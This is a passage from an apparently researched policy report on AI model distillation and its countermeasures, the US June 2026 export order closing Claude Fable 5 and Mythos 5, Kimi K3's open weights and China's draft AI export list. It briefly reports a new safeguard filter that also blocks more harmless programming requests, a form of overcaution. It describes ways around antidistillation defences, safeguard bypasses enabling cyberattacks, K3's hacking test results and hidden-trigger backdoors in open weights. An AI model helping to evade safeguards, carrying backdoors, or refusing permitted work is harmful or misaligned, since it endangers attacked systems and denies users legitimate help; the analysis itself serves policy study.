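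Javaheri and colleagues think that detecting distillation across many requests is the most promising defence, but existing systems seem to find distillation campaigns mainly after the model has answered many requests. To prevent distillation, a system would have to link accounts in different countries and on different services while the accounts are still being used to query the model.

If a reseller spreads its accounts over three American companies, each sees only part of the pattern, so sharing intelligence would help them detect it. Anthropic says it passes technical details to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. In October, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation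 attacks*). But if one company wrongly suspects a customer and shares that suspicion, the customer may lose access to several services at once, with no obvious place to appeal.

### Hiding the reasoning

The large American developers now usually hide a model's full reasoning and show customers a summary and the final answer. The smaller models distilled from R1 were trained on that kind of full reasoning. Lambert has argued that data without it would be very hard to train on.

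In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues found a way around this using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They trained a 3-billion-parameter student on material derived from the summaries and answers that ordinary customers see. In a preliminary test with open models, a student trained this way did worse immediately after distillation than one trained on the teacher's full reasoning, but the difference was essentially gone after reinforcement learning. The two kinds of student also ended up performing similarly with Claude and GPT-5 mini, for which the researchers could obtain the full reasoning for comparison.

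The experiments covered only mathematics and small student models, so they don't show that the same would happen with a frontier-sized student or with long programming tasks. They suggest that hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. A model's owner could reveal even less, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the steps, and a competitor can train a model on those steps.

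The summaries also make things harder for honest users. A person checking an important answer can't follow every step that led to it, and a developer whose program goes wrong has less information for finding the error. Aside from their effect on distillation, summaries can keep passwords and other private data in a model's reasoning from reaching the customer.

### Altering the answers

The agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" for accounts they suspect, so that the answers are less useful as training data. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this. The best known, antidistillation sampling, shifts the teacher model's word choices towards text that would make a student model worse at a chosen task. It is meant to keep the answers useful to readers.

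Javaheri and colleagues tested this with a half-billion-parameter student model and three strengths of alteration, which reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Immediately after distillation, the students trained on altered answers did worse than one trained on unaltered answers, as intended. But after reinforcement learning, the students trained on the two milder versions had nearly caught up with it, and they did better than a student trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

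Only the strongest version caused lasting harm, by making the teacher perform very badly. The researchers argue that even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service, because customers could switch to a competitor.

Other researchers have tried to reduce that drawback. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that two earlier methods leave visible oddities in the text, which a distiller could notice and remove. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes letting the teacher model finish its answer, then rewriting the reasoning to make its structure harder for a student model to learn. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) has a similar aim but adjusts the teacher's word probabilities.

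*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) instead changes the style of the reasoning. It cites evidence that much of what a distilled student model gains comes from copying how a good solution is laid out, including when to check a step or try again. If so, writing the reasoning in an unusual style could make it less useful for training a student while leaving the facts intact. A student may still recover through later reinforcement learning, so any such method needs testing after that stage as well.

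Under the advisory's version, which secretly makes answers worse, an honest engineer flagged by mistake may also use a faulty calculation without any warning. A customer whose account is suspended by mistake at least knows something is wrong. The watermarks described earlier avoid this risk because they leave the quality of answers largely intact, but they only help an owner identify a student model after it has been trained.

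Refusing a topic altogether works better when the danger is concentrated in that topic. Fable 5's refusals on cybersecurity limited what a rival could learn about hacking, but they also turned away defenders with the same questions. A model's owner can't refuse programming questions in general, because many of its customers pay for programming help.

### What the law says about answers

Most large developers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. A customer who does so is in breach of contract, and the developer can close the account. But suing a company in China is slow, and a judgment may be impossible to enforce there. Lambert notes that American academics and small developers used to worry about these clauses, but model owners took no action against those groups.

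The White House has concluded that the main federal anti-hacking law and trade secret law are not enough to deal with large-scale distillation, according to the Taiwanese report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). These laws fit the problem poorly because, although a distiller may use a false name, the system answers its questions normally, and the owner sends the same kind of answer to millions of other customers.

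Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that US export law covers technical information about weapons and other controlled goods, whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with plain questions. Each produced information on at least one category of military equipment that would probably need an export licence, although nobody checked the information by building the items.

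The company that runs the model is probably the exporter in such a case, since it decides who gets access. The publication exclusion may not apply, because an answer to one customer isn't available to the public. Neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department has given companies authoritative guidance on this.

Distillation mostly falls outside these rules. A distiller can ask for solutions to school mathematics, repairs to ordinary programs and plans for routine office tasks. None of the answers contains controlled technology, so sending them to China needs no licence. Export law applies to the content of each answer and does not cover what a student model could learn from ten million of them.

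The Commerce Department could try to control access to the model instead of the answers. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it held that using software remotely over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions, and that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power to control remote access. The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models departed from the opinions by treating access through an API as a controlled release.

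### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

On 15 April 2026 Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced a bill aimed directly at distillation, H.R. 8283. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's abilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also meet at least one of three conditions:

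1. It gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
2. It uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials.
3. It breaks terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another model.

Officials could infer the purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of the queries, much as Anthropic did. The State Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to assess which foreign entities had carried out such attacks or sold the accounts for them. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, it would also create a public list of attackers, who could then face sanctions or be added to the Entity List. American exporters generally need a licence to supply companies on the Entity List.

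The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In June, Huizenga proposed adding its text to a larger House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it so that American companies would have more time to develop their models safely (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

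The third condition has drawn the most criticism because it makes a federal sanction depend on a private contract. A company can rewrite its terms at any time, and terms differ between companies. The bill's definition of an "entity of concern" also covers any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, wherever they live. As introduced, the bill could therefore apply to a French start-up that openly paid for a few thousand answers and violated the terms by training a small model on them.

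Critics cited in the Taiwanese report want the bill to allow the government to list only companies that have committed both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each company it lists, because it might otherwise rely on accusations from the company's competitors. The errors in the September advisory make publication a reasonable request, since a company accused of copying a model before that model existed should be able to point this out.

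Sanctions may not deter the companies much either. Z.AI was already on the Entity List when it released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. According to the agencies, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Freezing a company's American assets would hurt it more than being on the Entity List, but only if it has assets in the United States.

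The bill also protects only closed American models, so it would not stop a developer in a third country from learning from a distilled model that a Chinese company had published.

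## The June 2026 order closing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreigners

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would let the government punish companies that had already distilled a model. In June 2026, while Congress was still considering the bill, the Commerce Department used existing export law to tell Anthropic that no foreign national could use two of its closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until July.

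### From the first letter to the lifting

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government was worried that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use it to help attack computer systems. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreign nationals access without a licence, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

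The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including those employed by Anthropic. A German engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa counted as foreign, but a German colleague with permanent residence did not. A network address shows roughly where a customer is but does not show their citizenship. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users and kept its other models available.

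The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was avoidable. An official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding and says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

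On 26 June Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5. He dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed closed. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported, so OpenAI was under pressure too.

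Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to customers worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to in return:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

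Lutnick could restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Anthropic also offered government testers expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The government therefore gained some influence over models Anthropic had not yet built.

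### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. BIS had previously sent such letters to the chip company Nvidia.

Mayer Brown identifies two authorities behind the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives some factual support for such a risk. But the letter applied to every foreign person in the world, in effect stopping even a Canadian lawyer from using Fable 5, and the firm knows of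 no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

The order also controlled something new. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, but Lutnick named the models themselves in his letter. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not specify which item Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed for. Commerce did not rely on the old entry for weights, which would have been little use because it did not restrict API access.

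The hardest step is showing that answering a foreigner's question is an export. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives text, but never gets the weights, architecture or source code. BIS's earlier advisory opinions had treated this kind of remote use as outside export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 BIS said potential access to a technology is not a "release" because it doesn't reveal the technology. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the weights would have had a stronger legal basis, but would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, not its customers.

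Commerce could answer that customers can distil a model from its answers, so access to them amounts to a slow release of the model. The Harvard essay replies that the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though people can turn it back into readable source code with a good deal of work. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answers a release. The argument is a good one for foreigners inside the United States, but it doesn't settle the position of users abroad, because the deemed-export rule concerns only releases on American soil.

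Rozenshtein also considers whether some answers might be controlled technology, such as information for carrying out cyberattacks. To justify blocking every answer on those grounds, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides' dispute was about the quality of those safeguards.

Four House members, two from each party, raised some of these problems with Lutnick on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had carried out the consultation that the 2018 law requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether Commerce planned to send similar letters to other developers.

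### The Remote Access Security Act and the Legion lawsuit

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would have given the order a stronger legal basis. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked this power. The bill suggests this but does not prove it, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The bill was still pending when Commerce lifted the order, and it does not appear to have become law by December.

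One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that makes litigation software and has staff in Canada. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Fable 5 had been public for three days when the order arrived. Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond the 2018 law. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction to block its enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

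Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion back the model. No court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims since. Judges often dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone, but Lutnick reserved the right to impose the requirement again, which would give Legion a reason to continue. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. The order therefore ended without a court deciding whether it was legal, and Commerce could send the same kind of letter to another company.

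### A general rule for chips but not for models

In November BIS did issue a general rule on remote access, but it covers chips. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips remotely even though the United States restricts their sale to China (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), took effect on 19 November and requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to such companies.

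This is legally much simpler than the June order because the licence requirement attaches to the chip, a physical object that someone ships, resells or puts to a new use. BIS did not have to claim that renting a computer is an export. A closed model has no equivalent object, since its weights can stay on one American server while people in a hundred countries use it.

The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091 for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. So in December 2026 the United States had no general export rule written for model weights or for access to models. It had the precedent of a letter to one company, and a voluntary framework, set up by an executive order of 2 June, under which developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release.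 HSF Kramer doubts that developers will treat the framework as voluntary now that they have seen what Commerce can do to a company at short notice.

### Why the shutdown worked at once

The order took effect within hours because customers could reach the weights only through servers run by Anthropic or by cloud companies that hosted its models. Anthropic only had to make those servers refuse requests, and restoring access was almost as easy. It didn't need its users to cooperate, and the government didn't need to know who they were.

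If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same letter would have achieved very little, because three days is enough time to download even a very large model. Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to delete its own files, as Meta tried to have links to LLaMA removed in 2023, but people in other countries who already had copies could have kept using and sharing them.

The shutdown also could not recover answers that customers had already received. At the pace Anthropic alleges for Alibaba's campaign, roughly 640,000 exchanges a day, a distiller could have collected about 1.9 million answers from Fable 5 in the three days before the order, more than twice the size of the training set for R1's distilled models. There is no public evidence that anyone did this.

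The shutdown could still have slowed a distiller that needed more time. Because of it, Fable 5 had been available for only about three and a half weeks when US officials accused Moonshot of distilling it for Kimi K3, so Fable 5's answers are even less likely to have contributed much to the model.

The order specified which models to close, but to keep out foreign military intelligence services, Anthropic had to shut out American hospitals and banks too. A better identity check would shut out fewer Americans, and Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. But a foreign intelligence service can use an American's account or buy access through the kind of reseller that Chinese companies allegedly used, so the check would most easily exclude honest foreigners.

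### Competitors' offers of models without a switch

On 13 June, the day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. It advertised borderless access to a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers worldwide to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

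Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. That is believable for the advertising, which a company can rewrite overnight, but much less so for the models, because training one like GLM-5.2 takes longer than a day. Z.AI must have had the model nearly ready, so the order affected at most when the company released it and how the company described it.

CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the frontier, so it was not a replacement for Fable 5 either. But Z.AI could guarantee that no government would be able to switch off a copy that a customer had already downloaded. A foreign bank choosing a model for the next five years may value that guarantee more than a few points on a benchmark.

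According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. This matters in the long run because governments decide what public agencies buy, and some are already funding national models built on open weights.

### Whether users actually moved

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that when Washington shows it can cut off access overnight, foreign customers see depending on American AI as a risk and turn to open models, many of them Chinese. They support this with figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

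These figures can't show that the order drove users away. Most of the period they cover came before the order, and Graylin and Rosenwasser published their article on 1 July, the day Fable 5 came back. Chinese models were already cheap and improving quickly. The two percentages may also measure different things, because one is a share of all traffic and the other a share among the top models. OpenRouter's customers are developers who chose a service that makes switching easy. The figures leave out people who use Claude through Anthropic's own app and companies that run downloaded weights on their own servers.

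A better test would compare weekly use before 12 June, during the shutdown and after 1 July, separately for American and foreign customers. Both groups lost Fable 5 and had the same reason to look for a temporary substitute, but only the foreigners had learned that the government might single them out. If foreigners moved to open models in greater numbers than Americans and stayed there after Fable 5 returned, that would be good evidence for Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument. If both groups left and returned at the same time, they were probably just coping with an outage. The release of GLM-5.2 on the second day complicates this comparison, since some people would have tried it anyway.

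There seem to be no published data for that comparison, and the little evidence available after the shutdown points to ordinary competition. In July Anthropic decided to keep Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions after planning to remove it. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change mainly to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed American model, and perhaps to a lesser extent from the Chinese model Kimi K3. One commentator's view of one pricing decision is weak evidence about foreign banks or ministries, which can take a year or more to change suppliers.

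### What a short denial is worth

The argument for the order is that access can be restored, but the damage from a serious attack often can't be undone. If a new model gives attackers an ability they can't get elsewhere, closing it for two weeks while engineers repair the safeguards may do little harm by comparison. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that a model with strong hacking abilities could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed. Lutnick's supporters can also point out that the pressure led Anthropic to repair the safeguards. Anthropic says it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

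But the benefit depends on whether attackers could get the ability elsewhere. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in the report that prompted the order, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which an American order can't withdraw. If Anthropic is right, the order kept almost nothing from a determined attacker. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Commerce has not published evidence against it.

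The case for denying access was stronger for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. But only vetted partners had Mythos 5, and they were using it for defence. CEPA, an American think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt the defenders it was supposed to help. Lutnick seems to have partly accepted this, since he restored some defenders' access first.

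The security benefit of denying access grows with each day that attackers go without an ability, but much of the damage to trust comes on the first day, when customers discover that the government can cut off their access. A short order therefore does most of the political damage of a long one in exchange for only a few days of protection. That makes sense in an emergency, when those days give someone time to fix a dangerous flaw, but it is a poor way to deal with an ability that other models already have.

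Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the order on the lack of a standard US process for judging how serious a security problem in a frontier model is and choosing a proportionate remedy. The government could, for example, have required Anthropic to block the disputed kind of request until it had built a better filter, leaving the rest of the model available. The administration's account is that it asked for a repair first. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says Anthropic refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. A standard process would at least have produced a record of who asked for what and given foreign customers some idea of when they might lose access again.

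## Kimi K3 and China's proposed export list

Commerce could close Fable 5 because Anthropic is an American company and had not released the model's weights. It had no such power over Moonshot AI, which is based in Beijing. On 16 July 2026, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) described K3's overall ability as close to that of the leading closed models.

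At first K3 was available only as an online service. Within days Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve the customers Moonshot was turning away. Moonshot scheduled their release for 27 July, as shown on the countdown page, Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026).

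US officials therefore knew when the weights were coming. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft" (Ryan Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). The next day the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Moonshot published the weights on schedule anyway, along with a technical report and three of its training tools (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

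### What it takes to run K3

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 TB, which is about 4.5 bits per weight. Moonshot used 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage of training onwards, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, so users can't shrink the file to a quarter of its size as they could with a model released at 16 bits. NVIDIA lists its Blackwell generation of chips as the supported hardware. The RTX 5090 gaming card belongs to that generation, but just holding the weights would take 49 of these 32 GB cards.

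Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 896 experts and picks 16 for each token. If nearly all the parameters are in the experts, each token uses about 50 billion parameters, or 25 GB at 4 bits. That is three times as much as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs, so K3 is slow on any machine that has to fetch experts from ordinary memory. The home-built server with Optane modules generated 3.11 tokens per second.

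Publishing K3's weights therefore made the model usable by any company that can rent a large enough server, but by very few private individuals. Someone with one gaming card benefits only if a developer trains a much smaller model on K3's output, and small models lag behind large ones. Developers already train on the output of Moonshot's models. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia, the American AI company Thinking Machines used data generated by the earlier Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune its Inkling model.

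The licence matters mainly to large hosting companies, because Moonshot can sue a big host that breaks the terms but has no practical way to find a private user who does. In July 2025, Moonshot only asked very large businesses using Kimi K2 to display the model's name. For K3, a company that sells access to models and has revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially. Willison notes that Moonshot doesn't describe this as an "open source" licence, although Fortune (2026) reports that its press release called K3 an open-source model. On the day the weights came out, seven providers already offered K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

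### How far open weights trail the frontier

Moonshot published the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, 100 days after K3's. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far each release was behind publicly available closed models. The gap is the time from the first day a closed model matched or beat the open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

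| Open-weight model | Company's country | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 27 July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

These lags are the shortest each model will have, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the beginning of September, while the newest closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

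K3's lag would have grown from 95 days in July to 195 just before K3.1 Pro replaced it, unless another open model overtook it in between. It would average about 145 days, or nearly five months, which is between Epoch AI's average of four months for 2026 and the six months that CAISI's results imply for GLM-5.2. The three estimates are therefore closer than the release-day figures suggest.

Raschka's method tends to understate the lag in two ways. Raschka points out that companies may have had private models that reached the same scores earlier. Public scores also rise in jumps. If a closed model scores 300 and its successor 340, an open model that scores 305 counts as level with the successor, although it is barely better than the older model. The method also relies on a single index, and Epoch AI found that open models do worse on tests with private questions.

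The figures still allow a rough check on the June order. The first closed model to reach K3.1 Pro's score was Fable 5.1, so K3.1 Pro must score higher than the original Fable 5. So 148 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, anyone in the world could download a model that beat it on this index. If Commerce had kept Fable 5 closed to foreigners, it could have denied them that general level of ability for less than five months.

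### K3's ability to attack computers

General scores are a poor guide to a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Four days before the weights came out, the British and American government testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked K3 to write a working attack for each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field. But the score includes credit for partial progress, and K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

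The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

One success in ten may be enough for a patient attacker. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost $300 to $1,500 at the hosted price. But the simulation had no defenders and did not penalize failed attempts. On a real network, the first few failures might set off an alarm.

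The practical gap between K3 and its American rivals may also be smaller than the scores suggest. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers use those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Even if they had, someone running the weights on their own machine could have bypassed them, as CAISI noted about GLM-5.2.

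So, at least in July, the closed models led K3 in hacking by much more than K3's general lag of about three months would suggest. The assessment doesn't cover the newer K3.1 Pro.

### American options against foreign open weights

US export controls restrict what leaves the United States and what others do with certain American technology. An American who downloads K3 receives a file from a foreign company, and a Brazilian who downloads it may have no connection with the United States. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered some models trained abroad on American chips, exempted published weights. A country can therefore keep its companies' models closed and still lose its advantage as soon as a company elsewhere publishes an equally good one.

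The US government can still act against the company. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing could slow a company's next model by making American chips harder to buy, but Z.AI's listing did not stop it from publishing GLM-5.2.

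Fedasiuk wants the government to sanction Chinese laboratories for industrial-scale fraud, but not to ban distillation itself. Fedasiuk argues that every AI laboratory distils, and that a ban would be unenforceable because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. If American companies somehow made their models impossible to distil, they would protect two or three of themselves and harm every other developer. Like Lambert and Millidge, Fedasiuk expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese laboratories without halting them.

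This is narrower than the House bill on model theft, under which breaking a company's terms of service could be enough. The government would have to prove false identities and evasion, and Anthropic has fairly good evidence of both. The government would not have to prove how much a model had gained.

Sequoia is more pessimistic about enforcement. It supports tighter identity checks and action against resellers, but doesn't expect them to stop distillers backed by a state. It also gives distillation more weight than Fedasiuk does. Sequoia argues that even if distillation accounts for only a small part of what a Chinese model can do, it may account for much of the model's lead over American open models, whose developers may not use GPT's or Claude's answers in the same way. Under either view, sanctions on Moonshot would leave every copy of K3 already released working.

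The US government has since sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry objected on 20 October, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry credited Chinese progress to basic research and sustained investment, and said it would take "all necessary measures" to protect its companies. Retaliation is therefore one of the risks to weigh against any delay the sanctions bring.

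Limits on using or hosting Chinese models would work differently, because they bind Americans. According to Fedasiuk, one camp in Washington wants to keep these models out of American infrastructure, while another, including many software developers who rely on them, warns of the cost. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. (Nvidia sells chips to people who run models of either kind.)

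The downside would now be considerable. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open-weight models rose from 7% of traffic in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026 at Vercel, an American company that passes developers' requests to many models. These figures include American and European open models as well as Chinese ones.

A hosting ban would be easy to enforce at first. In September, Nvidia bought Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion, so the main site for downloading weights now belongs to one of America's largest companies. The government could order Hugging Face to remove K3 and American hosts to stop serving it. That would keep K3 away from most American businesses, but people abroad could get it from a Chinese site.

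Such a ban makes more sense as protection against hidden flaws than as a way to contain K3's abilities. Sequoia says a developer could train a model to misbehave only when it sees a rare trigger, and that this behaviour can survive later training. A user who has the weights still can't prove that no such trigger exists. Sequoia does not accuse any Chinese company of doing this, but considers the risk unacceptable in defence and critical infrastructure.

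Its main proposal is for American companies to compete by continuing to build open base models, while frontier developers sell verified companies in allied countries the right to train on their models' answers. Developers could license models somewhat behind the frontier and keep the most sensitive biological and hacking abilities closed. If they refused to sell these rights, the government might make doing so a condition of large federal contracts. Sequoia invests in technology start-ups, which would benefit from the proposal.

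A strong American open model would give foreign and domestic users an alternative to Chinese ones, and Ergo is an early example. But it wouldn't keep AI inside the United States. If a start-up trained a model on Claude's answers under licence and published it, Moonshot could download it the same day without using fake accounts. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objects more broadly that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models, so it has an interest too.

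### What China's draft would control

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 40 additions, of which 14 are prohibited and 26 restricted. Of the 40, 23 concern AI.

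The proposed list would prohibit, among other things, exports of the core technology of large models trained on data that China classes as "core", and of high-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. It would also prohibit exports of tools that use AI to write and mutate malicious software. The commerce ministry cited preventing such misuse as one reason for the controls, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

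For most commercial models the restricted entries matter more. Rong Zhihui, in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, lists three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

- at least 10²⁶ operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- ability among the top ten in the world

The first limit, 10²⁶ operations, is the same number the Biden administration chose. It would rarely apply to a mixture-of-experts model. If K3 uses 50 billion parameters per token, Moonshot would have to train it on about 330 trillion tokens to reach that limit, about 22 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used. K3 is well over the parameter limit, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is under that limit but in the top ten, according to Rong.

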